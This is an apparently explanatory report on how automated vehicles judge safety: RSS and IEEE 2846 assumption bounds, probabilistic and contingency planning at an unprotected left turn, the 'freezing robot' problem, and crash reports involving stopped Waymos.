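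Each assumption is an upper or lower bound, written as a symbol without a number. For example, the braking β of the vehicle in front must stay at or below some β_max. One developer could set β_max at 6 metres per second squared and a competitor could set it at 10, and both would have considered the assumption. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard relies on regulators or manufacturers to refine the assumptions, and that it doesn't specify how the vehicle's intended behaviour and operating area should affect them.

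When the standard appeared, IEEE found only two precedents for such numbers in regulation. German regulation lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, which would make the gap in the motorway example 123 metres. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes braking as an emergency manoeuvre if the system demands more than 5 metres per second squared.

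The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't settle the numbers either, because it sets no minimum rate for a behaviour to count as foreseeable. The other driver's move in the Cruise crash was rare but measurable, at about eight per million left turns. A vehicle would have to allow for it if the cut-off were one in a million but not if it were one in a thousand, and choosing the cut-off is a decision about acceptable risk.

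IEEE (2025) later published the recommended practice IEEE 3321-2024, which describes ways to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and check the choice against performance goals. The standard also has an approved amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025. *WG*, the IEEE working group's page, describes the same basic structure after the amendment: a minimum set of assumptions, a list of attributes that safety models share, and methods for checking that a model takes the assumptions into account. The standard still does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and neither it nor the recommended practice guarantees that the whole system is safe.

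*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that IEEE 2846 prescribes neither a procedure for assessing conformity nor the behaviour expected of the automated vehicle itself, so two vehicles that conform may still be unsafe with each other. The rear car that planned for braking of 6 and the front car that braked at 8 could both have met the standard. The RSS proof that nobody collides requires all the cars to share compatible limits, which IEEE 2846 doesn't provide because it sets no numbers.

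### Reading the bounds from traffic

One way to get numbers is to measure what people do. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the IEEE method to nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The video shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated one car after another as the automated vehicle, looked for four of the standard's situations and recorded how nearby road users moved. The highest value recorded for each kind of road user became the upper bound.

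In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the front vehicle never braked harder than 2.01 metres per second squared. The hardest braking by cyclists was 2.46. Both are far below the 6 to 10 that designers and regulators assume, most likely because nobody had to make an emergency stop during the recordings. If the 328 cases were independent, the true rate of emergency stops could still be as high as about one in 110, at 95% confidence.

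A car that relied on the bound of 2.01 metres per second squared would follow dangerously closely. At 50 km/h, with the rear-car values from the motorway example, the bound gives a required gap of about 9 metres. If the front car braked at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car would need a gap of 39 metres.

The highest recorded value can also be too high. Among 1,464 pedestrians crossing the road, the top speed was 8.24 metres per second, a fast sprint, and the top acceleration was 6.45 metres per second squared. That acceleration is more than twice the estimate of 3.09 that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite for the sprinter Usain Bolt, so it probably reflects a tracking error. If the maximum is used as the bound, a single error like this can set it for everyone.

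Even a plausible maximum can be hard to use in a rule, as sideways movement shows. Vehicles alongside the car reached a sideways acceleration of 1.18 metres per second squared. If a rule assumed that a neighbour could keep that up for a two-second response time, the neighbour would move 2.4 metres sideways, and the rule would treat any passing in adjacent lanes as unsafe. Intel's library assumes only 0.2 metres per second squared, a value chosen so that cars 2 metres wide can pass each other in lanes 3 metres wide. The measured peaks in acceleration were too brief to produce a large movement. The highest sideways speed that Certad and colleagues recorded for these vehicles was 0.31 metres per second, or about 60 centimetres in two seconds. Bounding the speed as well as the acceleration, as the IEEE standard does in this situation, rules out much of the unrealistic movement that an acceleration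 limit alone would allow.

### Unknown brakes and changing roads

The most detailed criticism of RSS concerns the physics. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what information a car would need to use the formula. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast, so the criticism came from a project meant to improve RSS.

The front car may have better tyres or brakes than expected for its model. The automated car's own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. Both cars' braking depends on road friction, which can change within metres. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice. Downhill slopes reduce braking, and so do bends, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car.

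Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap a car needs behind another when both travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the rear car has a half-second response time. When both brake well, as on a dry road, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the front car is not, it is 695 metres. Across all the combinations they considered, the gap ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres. No single value suits all conditions, because the worst-case gap would be impractical on a dry summer day and a gap suited to that day would be too short on ice.

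Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. Its proof requires the front car to brake harder than the rear car. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared follows a lorry that can manage only 4, both at 30 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before. The car can stop in a shorter distance than the lorry, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the car gains 3.5 metres on the lorry during the response time and another 6.1 before it slows to the lorry's speed. It needs a gap of 9.6 metres to avoid hitting the lorry while both are still moving. They added a term to the formula for such cases.

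To handle uncertainty about brakes and friction, they proposed dividing the conditions in which the car may drive into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill. Each region has its own limits, and the proof holds inside it. The system uses probability only to judge which region it is in. When the temperature is near freezing, for example, a car approaching a bridge would switch to a region that allows for ice before detecting any.

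Koopman and colleagues accept that this may seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere. The guarantee now depends on choosing the right region, which a car can do well only if it can tell the regions apart. They suggest that it might test its brakes from time to time. They still prefer using regions to putting probabilities into the formula, which would weaken the proof, or to picking a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, which in their view hides the problem. Some events would exceed any region's limits, such as a boulder that falls on the road and stops the front car.

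### Pedestrians, junctions and hidden areas

RSS's rules for pedestrians depend heavily on who has priority. In a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, the car must allow for a standing person to set off in any direction. If the person accelerates for a half-second response time and then brakes, both at 2 metres per second squared, they could move 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may proceed as if the person will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, the car must stop. If it can't stop in time and hits the pedestrian, it is not responsible under the rules.

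This gives a definite answer for the pedestrian at the kerb, a case TTC could not represent. But the answer depends on who has priority, not on how likely the pedestrian is to step out. A child looking at a ball in the road and an adult looking at a phone get the same treatment if they stand in the same place.

At junctions, a car without priority may enter if the driver who has priority can still stop in time. With Intel's values for other drivers (a two-second response time, acceleration of up to 3.5 metres per second squared and braking of at least 4), an oncoming car at 15 metres per second needs 97.5 metres to stop. In the left-turn example it is 60 metres away, so the driverless car has to wait, even if the other driver would have braked gently and let it through.

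Absolute safety is also impractical where a car's view is blocked. If the car had to assume that a vehicle might come round every corner at any speed, it could never join a main road. RSS therefore lets it assume a maximum speed for road users it can't see, depending on the place and who has priority. The car may also assume that a person hidden behind a parked vehicle won't dart out. Koopman and colleagues agree that treating every parked car as if a child were about to run from behind it would cause permanent gridlock. They would adjust the assumption to the circumstances, so that the car drives more cautiously when children are nearby and very slowly once a ball has rolled into the street.

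The vehicle in front can also hide a stationary car, then reveal it by swerving at the last moment. At 30 metres per second, a following car that could brake at 10 metres per second squared would need a gap of about 45 metres to stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that requirement because ordinary motorway drivers keep much smaller gaps. They let the following car assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. The UDV figures suggest that this assumption is often false. If it fails and the following car hits the stationary one, the driver who swerved has broken the rules without being part of the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that responsibility may then be unclear.

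### Several vehicles and drivers who ignore the rules

In dense traffic, RSS checks each other road user separately. Each check limits how much the car may accelerate or sets how hard it must brake, and the car follows the strictest result. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up to get away from a tailgater. That requirement could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front, and the system would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation.

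Swerving is harder to analyse one pair of vehicles at a time, because a swerve changes which vehicle is following which. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) extends the proof to blocks of vehicles that may swerve as well as brake. In one case, a car must leave enough room to brake for the vehicle two places ahead after a delay of two response times, because the vehicle between them may react first and then move aside. The resulting distances are shorter than the RSS distances at high speed, and at low speed the cars can go back to the RSS distance.

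The RSS rules do not make other drivers comply. When another driver moves into the 111-metre gap and leaves 40 metres, that driver is responsible under RSS for cutting in, but the automated car still has to drop back 71 metres to restore its distance. If the driver behind is too close, the rules correctly assign blame to that driver but do nothing to prevent a collision. RSS also requires the car to avoid a crash where possible, which adds protection against drivers who break the rules. The car looks for an evasive manoeuvre that will work if the other driver keeps the same acceleration, so this part of RSS relies on the same kind of prediction as TTC.

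Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to end traffic accidents, because human drivers won't all follow it, but still sees a use for it in deciding who is liable. *Vision Zero* (2019), by Mobileye researchers, is more ambitious and proposes building a variant of RSS into driver assistance, so that human-driven cars would also keep safe distances, through mild interventions. Its guarantee also requires every road user to comply, but drivers who want full control could switch the system off.

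## Estimating what other road users will do

At the left turn, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) with Intel's values makes the driverless car wait, because the oncoming driver might be unable to stop in time. The car waits whether nine in ten oncoming drivers at the junction give way or hardly any do. A planner can use that difference if it assigns a probability to each intention the other driver might have and updates those probabilities as the other car moves. Bernhard (2022), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, classes time to collision (TTC) and RSS as deterministic methods, which judge safety from what the car can observe now. Probabilistic methods also consider how likely each possible future is.

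### Deciding without knowing the intention

The usual mathematical description of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). For the left turn, it consists of:

- states, which include both cars' positions and speeds and the other driver's intention
- actions, such as waiting, edging forward or turning
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action
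- rewards, such as a large penalty for a crash and a small one for each second of delay
- observations, which are what the sensors report, and which leave out the intention

Because the car cannot observe the whole state, it keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state. It updates the belief after every observation and picks the action with the best expected total reward. An action can be worthwhile just for the information it will reveal. Finding an exact solution is usually infeasible, since the planner would have to consider every belief that later observations could produce.

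A driving policy can also do well against the drivers it trained with but badly against others. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* simulated a junction where each oncoming vehicle was either cooperative or aggressive, and the automated car could not tell which. The policy with the best training score crossed successfully in 49.6% of tests with a wider range of drivers. A more cautious policy, trained to solve the same task in a different way, succeeded in 95.4%, with a somewhat lower average score.

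### The left turn in numbers

Suppose that 70% of oncoming drivers at this junction yield to a turning car. The driverless car sees the oncoming car slow slightly. Of the drivers who mean to yield, 60% slow like this, and so do 10% of those who don't. Bayes' rule gives:

P(yield | slowing) = (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.45 ≈ 0.93

The chance that the driver won't yield has fallen from 30% to 6.7%. If turning in front of a driver who doesn't yield causes a crash half the time, the risk of a crash is 3.3%, or one crash in 30 turns. Cruise had made more than 123,560 driverless left turns by the time of its recall. If one in a hundred had carried this risk, those turns would have caused about 41 crashes.

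More sightings of the car slowing reduce the risk quickly, provided that each one is independent evidence:

| Times the car is seen slowing | Chance that the driver won't yield | Risk of a crash if the car turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 15% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A rule such as "turn if the risk is below x" therefore requires two sightings when x is 1%, and seven when x is one in a million. At one sighting every half-second, seven take three and a half seconds, and a driver who holds speed reaches the crossing point after four seconds. The sightings also aren't really independent, because a car that was slowing half a second ago is probably still slowing, whatever the reason. If the driver is braking for a pothole, seven sightings give little more evidence about yielding than one does.

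The result also depends on estimated figures. If 20% of non-yielding drivers slow slightly, instead of 10%, the risk after one sighting is 6.3%. If 90% of drivers at the junction yield, instead of 70%, the risk is 0.9%. With x at 1%, the car would turn after one sighting at a junction where 90% of drivers yield but wait at one where 70% do, so an error in the local yielding rate can change the decision. The rule also does not account for how severe the crash would be or how much the car could learn by waiting another half-second.

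### Limits on the probability of a collision

Engineers call a rule that requires safety with at least a set probability a chance constraint. *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Benciolini, Fink and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version. The planner looks for the steering and acceleration with the lowest cost over the next N time steps, on condition that the car is in a safe position at each step with probability at least β. It carries out the first step, measures the traffic again and makes a new plan.

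The limit applies to each step separately, so with β at 99% and 20 steps, the chance of a collision somewhere in the plan could be almost one in five. Replanning normally reduces this risk because the car can react before it reaches the later steps, but Benciolini and colleagues point out that the method gives no guarantee against a collision.

*CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to a whole plan. Its planner, which can also use detections from roadside sensors, considers up to six possible futures for each nearby road user. For each candidate plan, it takes each road user in turn and adds up the probabilities of the futures in which the car and that road user don't collide within four seconds. It then multiplies these totals together, as if the road users behaved independently. A plan passes if the product is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the "risk budget".

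Li and colleagues set δ at 0.3, so a plan with a 30% predicted chance of collision can pass. The actual risk should be lower, because the prediction assumes that the car will keep to its plan for four seconds, whereas the planner chooses again every 0.2 seconds. δ therefore isn't an acceptable crash rate and can't be derived from one. They chose it by testing values on recorded simulations. With δ at 0.1, the check warned before all 11 of the unaided planner's collisions, typically 5.9 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm at 11.4% of the steps in scenarios without conflict. With δ at 0.5, false alarms fell to 3.3%, but the check missed three of the collisions and typically warned only 1.9 seconds ahead. They found no value at which the trade-off clearly changed, so the choice of threshold is as open here as it was for TTC.

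Unlike a distance rule, a limit on collision probability can also become easier to meet when the forecast gets worse. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be anywhere in an area of 20 square metres, and the car's path covers 4 of them. The chance of a collision is 20%. If a poorer forecast spreads the same pedestrian over 800 square metres, the calculated chance falls to 0.5%, and the plan passes a 1% limit only because the forecast is worse. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, call this probability dilution. Moderately vague forecasts have the opposite effect and can make a robot stop altogether.

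Bernhard argues that calculating a meaningful collision risk while driving takes too much computation, and proposes instead to limit the share of time the car spends inside another vehicle's safety distance. Human drivers often enter this distance in dense traffic, so the share is large enough to measure, and an authority can compare the car's share with theirs. Bernhard intends the limit for speeds below 50 km/h, where crashes are less severe. However, the share does not directly measure how many violations end in a crash.

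### The worst outcomes and rare behaviour

Two plans can have the same average harm but differ in how bad their worst outcomes are. Suppose plan A has a 3% chance of a scrape with a harm of 1, and plan B has a 0.03% chance of a serious crash with a harm of 100. The average harm of each is 0.03. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst share of cases, for example the worst 1%. For plan A, all of those cases are scrapes, so the CVaR is 1. For plan B, 3% of those cases are serious crashes, so the CVaR is 3. A planner that minimises CVaR would therefore choose plan A.

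*Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems (2026)* calls CVaR indispensable for preventing severe outcomes but doesn't use it. One reason is that CVaR usually has to be estimated from many samples, which may take too long for real-time driving. Another is that the method mainly aims to avoid collisions of any kind. The estimate is also fragile. If the true chance of the serious crash in plan B is 0.003% rather than 0.03%, the plan's CVaR drops to 0.3 and plan B becomes the better choice.

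Prediction models are least reliable for rare events, because they learn from recordings in which nearly everybody drives normally. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how often large prediction errors occur in recordings from the United States, Europe and China. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the standard deviation of the prediction error. On average, the true acceleration was more than five standard deviations from the prediction about 71,000 times as often as it would be if errors followed a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), as many driver models assume.

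If the comparison is with a standard Gaussian, that average means about 4% of the accelerations were more than five standard deviations from the mean. No distribution can have more than 4% that far out if its standard deviation is correct, so the network probably underestimated the spread as well. Chen and colleagues propose a shifted power law, whose tail shrinks much more slowly. The deviations were on average 0.88 times as common as it predicts, which is a much better fit. But most sudden accelerations don't lead to a crash, and fitting them well doesn't establish how often a driver who seems to be yielding will go after all.

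A chance constraint has the same weakness. The stricter the limit, the rarer the behaviour that determines whether a plan meets it. At the left turn, meeting a 10% limit depends on ordinary drivers, who are common in the recordings, but meeting a limit of one in a million depends on drivers who slow down and then accelerate into the turning car.

### How well forecasts match events

A forecast is calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time, as *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty (2026)* explains. The left-turn calculation depends on calibration. If drivers given a 93% chance of yielding actually yield 80% of the time, the risk would be 10% rather than 3.3%. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy (2025)*, a survey, found that researchers had paid far less attention to calibration than to estimating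 uncertainty. Serfling and colleagues found no systematic comparison of planners' predicted collision probabilities with the collisions that followed.

Li and colleagues made a related comparison in simulation, using 15 hypothetical constant-speed paths at each moment. Using detections from the car and a roadside sensor, the predictor overestimated medium risks. The car would have hit somebody on 24% of paths with a predicted risk of 35%, and on 57% of those with a predicted risk of 75%.

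At the low end of the scale, by contrast, the predictions underestimated risk. Of the paths with a predicted risk of zero, 7.1% hit somebody when the predictor used only the car's own sensors, and 2.9% when it also had the roadside sensor's data. These aren't crash rates, because a real car would often brake in time. But even the strictest probability limit would have allowed those paths. Better forecasts alone wouldn't remove the problem. When Li and colleagues replaced the forecasts with what the detected road users actually did, 1.8% of the "zero-risk" paths still hit somebody, presumably because the sensors had missed some road users entirely.

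Many predictors of road users' movement give a most likely future position and a region around it that should contain the true position with a stated probability. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) show in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* that the standard training formula can make these regions too small or too large. They replaced that formula with one that compares how often the true position falls inside each region with how often it should, and that separately penalises errors in the most likely position. This made the stated probabilities more reliable on recordings of pedestrians, and a simulated robot that used the forecasts navigated better through the recorded crowds.

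Another approach, conformal prediction, measures a finished predictor's errors on separate recordings and draws a region large enough to have contained the true position in, say, 90% of them. The same rate is guaranteed for new traffic, but only on average and only if that traffic resembles the recordings. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization (2026)* applied the method to a simple forecast that every vehicle will keep its speed and heading, using driving data from Boston and Singapore. The region's radius grew from about 1 metre for forecasts half a second ahead to about 27 metres for forecasts six seconds ahead. A car that had to stay out of a circle 54 metres across could hardly enter a junction, though a better predictor would need smaller regions.

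A predictor guaranteed to be right 90% of the time on average can also be right much less often in the cases that matter most at a junction, such as unprotected left turns. In the same data, the error bound that covered 90% of forecasts rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres when vehicles were turning, but barely changed from Boston to Singapore. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles (2025)* found that the errors of several predictors fell into a low group and a high group. The high group made up 5.9% to 42.3% of cases, depending on the predictor and the data.

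### The other driver reacts

The other driver's 70% chance of yielding, which the calculation so far treats as fixed, depends partly on what the driverless car does. If the car edges forward, some drivers who would otherwise have gone first will brake. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a car in traffic as both receiving and sending signals. A car that hesitates between yielding and going can confuse other drivers and cause a crash or a jam.

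Bernhard gives an example in which caution misleads another driver. An automated car is turning left behind another vehicle when that vehicle brakes. The automated car brakes suddenly to keep its safe distance, and an oncoming driver who expected it to clear the junction runs into it.

*Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) identifies two opposite errors in planning around other drivers. A planner that treats other drivers' movements as fixed is underconfident. At a junction, it waits until the other car has passed because it cannot represent that the other driver might yield if it entered. A planner that chooses the best joint plan for both cars is overconfident because it assumes that the other driver will follow that plan.

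The risk of an action is harder to define because other road users react to it. A car that pushes into junctions may crash rarely because other people brake for it, and its low crash rate would then reflect their caution. The probabilities of what people will do also come from recordings of how they respond to human drivers, and people may respond differently to a car that pushes in more often or always gives way.

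### Contingency planning

At the left turn, the car doesn't have to decide everything at once. It can move to a point just short of the oncoming lane, watch the other driver, and then either turn or wait. A contingency plan has one shared first segment followed by a separate branch for each intention. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, give the cost that the planner minimises, which in simplified form is:

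J = J_shared + Σ b(g) J_branch(g)

Here g is one of the other driver's possible intentions, and b(g) is the car's current belief that the driver has that intention. The shared segment must avoid a collision for every g, while each branch must do so only for the intention it corresponds to.

In the worked example, turning immediately after the first sighting carries a risk of 3.3%. Suppose the car instead edges forward and turns only if it sees the other car slow again. If the second sighting is independent of the first, a driver who won't yield passes this test only 10% of the time, so the risk falls to 0.33%. However, the car will wait in 43% of cases, and in most of those the other driver would have yielded.

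A plan with a branch for each of the other driver's possible intentions works only if the car knows the intention by the time it has to choose a branch. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a left turn in which an oncoming driver might go straight on or turn left. When the car had to choose after about a third of a second, a time set by rule of thumb, it collided on average if it began by treating both intentions as equally likely or by favouring the wrong one. Guarding against both intentions throughout kept the cars 0.73 metres apart on average but left the automated car 6.9 metres from its goal.

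They then calculated how long the car might need to become 90% sure of the other driver's intention if that driver behaved as ambiguously as possible, and branched at that time. Starting from equal belief in each intention, the car finished 3.4 metres from its goal, and the average smallest gap was 0.55 metres. But the gaps varied by more than their average, so some runs were probably much closer. The calculation also reintroduces a bounded worst case, because it excludes any action that the model considers too unlikely given the other driver's true intention.

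Rhinehart and colleagues tested whether a planner could learn to probe the other driver's intention. They built left turns, right turns and overtaking manoeuvres in the driving simulator CARLA. In the left turn, the automated car first chose whether to enter the junction. If it did, the other car either yielded or kept going, and the automated car then chose whether to complete the turn. The training data came from scripted drives, some efficient, some too cautious and some dangerous. The model learned how each car's next movement depended on what both had done so far, and the planner used it to choose a way of reacting instead of a fixed path. They ran each planner 30 times on left turns, in places that were not in the training data:

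| Planner | Completed the turn | As fast as an expert, with no near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency planner | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Fixed path, other driver unaffected by it | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Joint plan, other driver assumed to follow it | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| No prediction of the other driver | 30 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The planner with a fixed path always waited for the other car to pass. The one with a joint plan had a near-collision every time the other driver didn't yield. The contingency planner also did best in the other two manoeuvres, scoring 27 out of 30 in each.

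The experiment shows that a fixed forecast can make a planner either too slow or too dangerous at the same junction, and that planning to react can avoid both. It is much weaker evidence about safety on the road, because the other drivers were scripts with a few possible responses, similar to those in the training data. Two failures in 30 are also consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

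Recent planners keep the same basic design. *CoPlanner (2025)* generates the shared segment and the later branches for all the vehicles together, so that other drivers' futures can depend on the car's own. Li and colleagues use a simpler form with two branches: after 0.4 seconds, the car either continues or brakes to a standstill. When they allowed only plans that were safe to continue, 30 of 85 simulated routes ended in a blockage or time-out, compared with 18 when they required only that the car be able to stop.

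As they acknowledge, their test counts a future as safe if at least one of the two branches is safe, even though the car may be unable to determine which branch to take. For example, if going is safe only when the other driver yields, and stopping is safe only when that driver doesn't, the plan scores 100%. Frequent replanning reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Benciolini and colleagues' planner combines probabilities with a worst-case check. It takes the first step of an efficient, probability-based plan only if that step would still leave a path that is safe against every allowed movement of other road users. Otherwise it follows a worst-case plan. As with RSS, the safety guarantee holds only while other road users stay within the assumed limits. If a driver goes outside those limits, for example by ignoring a traffic rule, there may be no safe path left, and the planner chooses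 the path with the lowest estimated probability of a collision.

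## When caution stops the car

When no path looks safe enough, most planners brake. In a crowd or heavy traffic, this can happen so often that the vehicle hardly moves. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this failure in robots moving among pedestrians and called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

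### How forecasts fill the room

Sensors measure where a person is now, but the robot needs to know where that person will be in a few seconds. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, starts from a common forecasting method, which assumes that each person keeps a constant velocity apart from random accelerations. At every step of the forecast, the uncertainty becomes:

Σ_next = A Σ Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ

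Here Σ describes the uncertainty in the person's position and velocity, A carries that uncertainty forward in time, and F W Fᵀ adds the effect of random accelerations. A new measurement would shrink Σ, but there are no measurements for future times, so the region where the person might be keeps growing.

Suppose the robot estimates a person's sideways position with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and their sideways speed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. Even without random accelerations, the standard deviation of the position after t seconds is √(0.1² + (0.3t)²). The range that should contain the person 95% of the time extends about 0.6 metres to either side after one second and 3 metres after five, which is enough to span a room 6 metres wide.

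The robot has to avoid the regions predicted for everybody at once. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), these regions can together block every possible movement, and the robot then either stops or swings back and forth between two directions. The constant-speed forecast for vehicles in the previous section had the same problem, because the radius of its region reached 27 metres after six seconds.

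An obvious fix is to shrink the regions. Some researchers did this by building more detailed models of how people walk. Others kept the forecast uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise, because the robot will measure again and replan before it gets there. Trautman accepts that this works in sparse crowds.

### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Trautman then supposes that the robot knows exactly where everybody will walk. The expected cost of a robot path f_R, given the observations z, is:

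J(f_R | z) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) p(f₁, …, f_n | z) df

The function c adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions, and p is the forecast for the n other people. With perfect prediction, each person has only one possible path, so the total is c(f_R, f₁, …, f_n). But each extra person takes up some of the fixed floor area. As n grows, even the best path has a higher value of c, until no free path remains. Uncertainty makes this problem worse, but perfect prediction would not solve it.

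For example, three people, each 50 centimetres wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. If they are evenly spaced, they leave four gaps of about 22 centimetres. A robot 50 centimetres wide would be stuck, even with a perfect forecast of the three people walking straight ahead. If they moved closer together, they would leave 90 centimetres free. People in crowds make room for each other like this all the time, but a planner that forecasts each person separately cannot represent it.

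Traffic can produce the same result at the left turn. The driverless car needs five seconds to clear the oncoming lane. If an oncoming car arrives every four seconds and the planner correctly predicts that none will slow down unprompted, the driverless car will wait until the light changes.

Trautman considers two ways to include other people's reactions. The first predicts how people will respond to whatever path the robot takes. If the model assumes that they will always give way, the robot becomes obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Trautman prefers the second, which forecasts the robot and the people together:

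p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) ψ × p(f_R | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(f_n | z)

Z scales the total probability to one. The term ψ links the separate forecasts by multiplying in a factor of 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²) for each pair at each time step. Here d is the distance between the pair, h sets how far apart they prefer to stay, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the pair are in the same place, 0.40 when they are h apart and 0.99 when they are 3h apart. Futures in which two people collide therefore become very unlikely, and futures in which everyone moves over a little become more likely. The robot follows its own part of the most likely joint future.

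Trautman tested this in 488 robot runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, where overhead cameras tracked the diners. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot whose planner did not account for people making room hit a wall while trying to avoid them.

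A joint forecast can also be wrong about a particular person. Trautman argues that as the robot gets closer, its observations will outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and it will go round somebody who doesn't yield. A slow robot has time to correct itself this way, but a car has much less, so it has a greater need for a contingency plan for drivers who don't yield.

### Hesitation and bad timing

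A robot can move badly long before it freezes. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that an automated car creeping across a junction and a robot merging too fast with pedestrians are both milder forms of freezing. They cite earlier crowd experiments in which performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while robots stopped completely only at 0.55 and above.

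They blame a misjudgement of other people's flexibility, meaning how willing people are to leave their preferred path. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a doorway from opposite sides, and the doorway is wide enough for both. If the robot predicts the pedestrian's path before planning its own, it calculates that there is no room and dodges aside. If it plans both paths together but assumes that the pedestrian is as flexible at the door as in open space, it predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then dash through, and it plans a similar dash itself. If it lets both parties' flexibility change as they approach, the robot and the pedestrian pass through together.

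This case shows how one wrong assumption could make a vehicle either too cautious or too aggressive. It is a single constructed example, which Sun and colleagues call anecdotal, so it doesn't establish how much of the hesitation on real roads comes from such assumptions.

### Crashes around cars that stop

A robot that freezes in a dining hall is mostly a nuisance, but other drivers can run into a car that stops on the road. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews crash reports Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026. It covers 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos in which somebody was hurt or an airbag went off. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

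| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo in some other way | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

At least 25 of the 48 crashes from behind weren't caused by excess caution. In 24, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a red light, as any driver should, and in one, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included a Waymo. The other 23 are harder to judge. Thirteen Waymos were moving, six were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and four had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger. Yielding may have been right in all six cases. To call a stop overcautious, an investigator would need to know what the car was reacting to, how hard it braked and whether a careful human would have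 done the same. Knowing how often drivers hit human-driven cars from behind on the same streets would also help, but the review doesn't report this.

In two of the crashes where a Waymo was hit from behind, it may have had no good reason to stop. One car stopped because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle, but there may not have been one. Another started moving, then stopped again and switched on its hazard lights, for reasons Waymo did not explain.

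The clearest harm from stopping came in a crash in which the Waymo itself was not hit. On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a car that Waymo had not cleared for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It could not continue and stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres beyond an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles joined the freeway and got round it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth driver tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two of its passengers reported back pain but declined to go to hospital.

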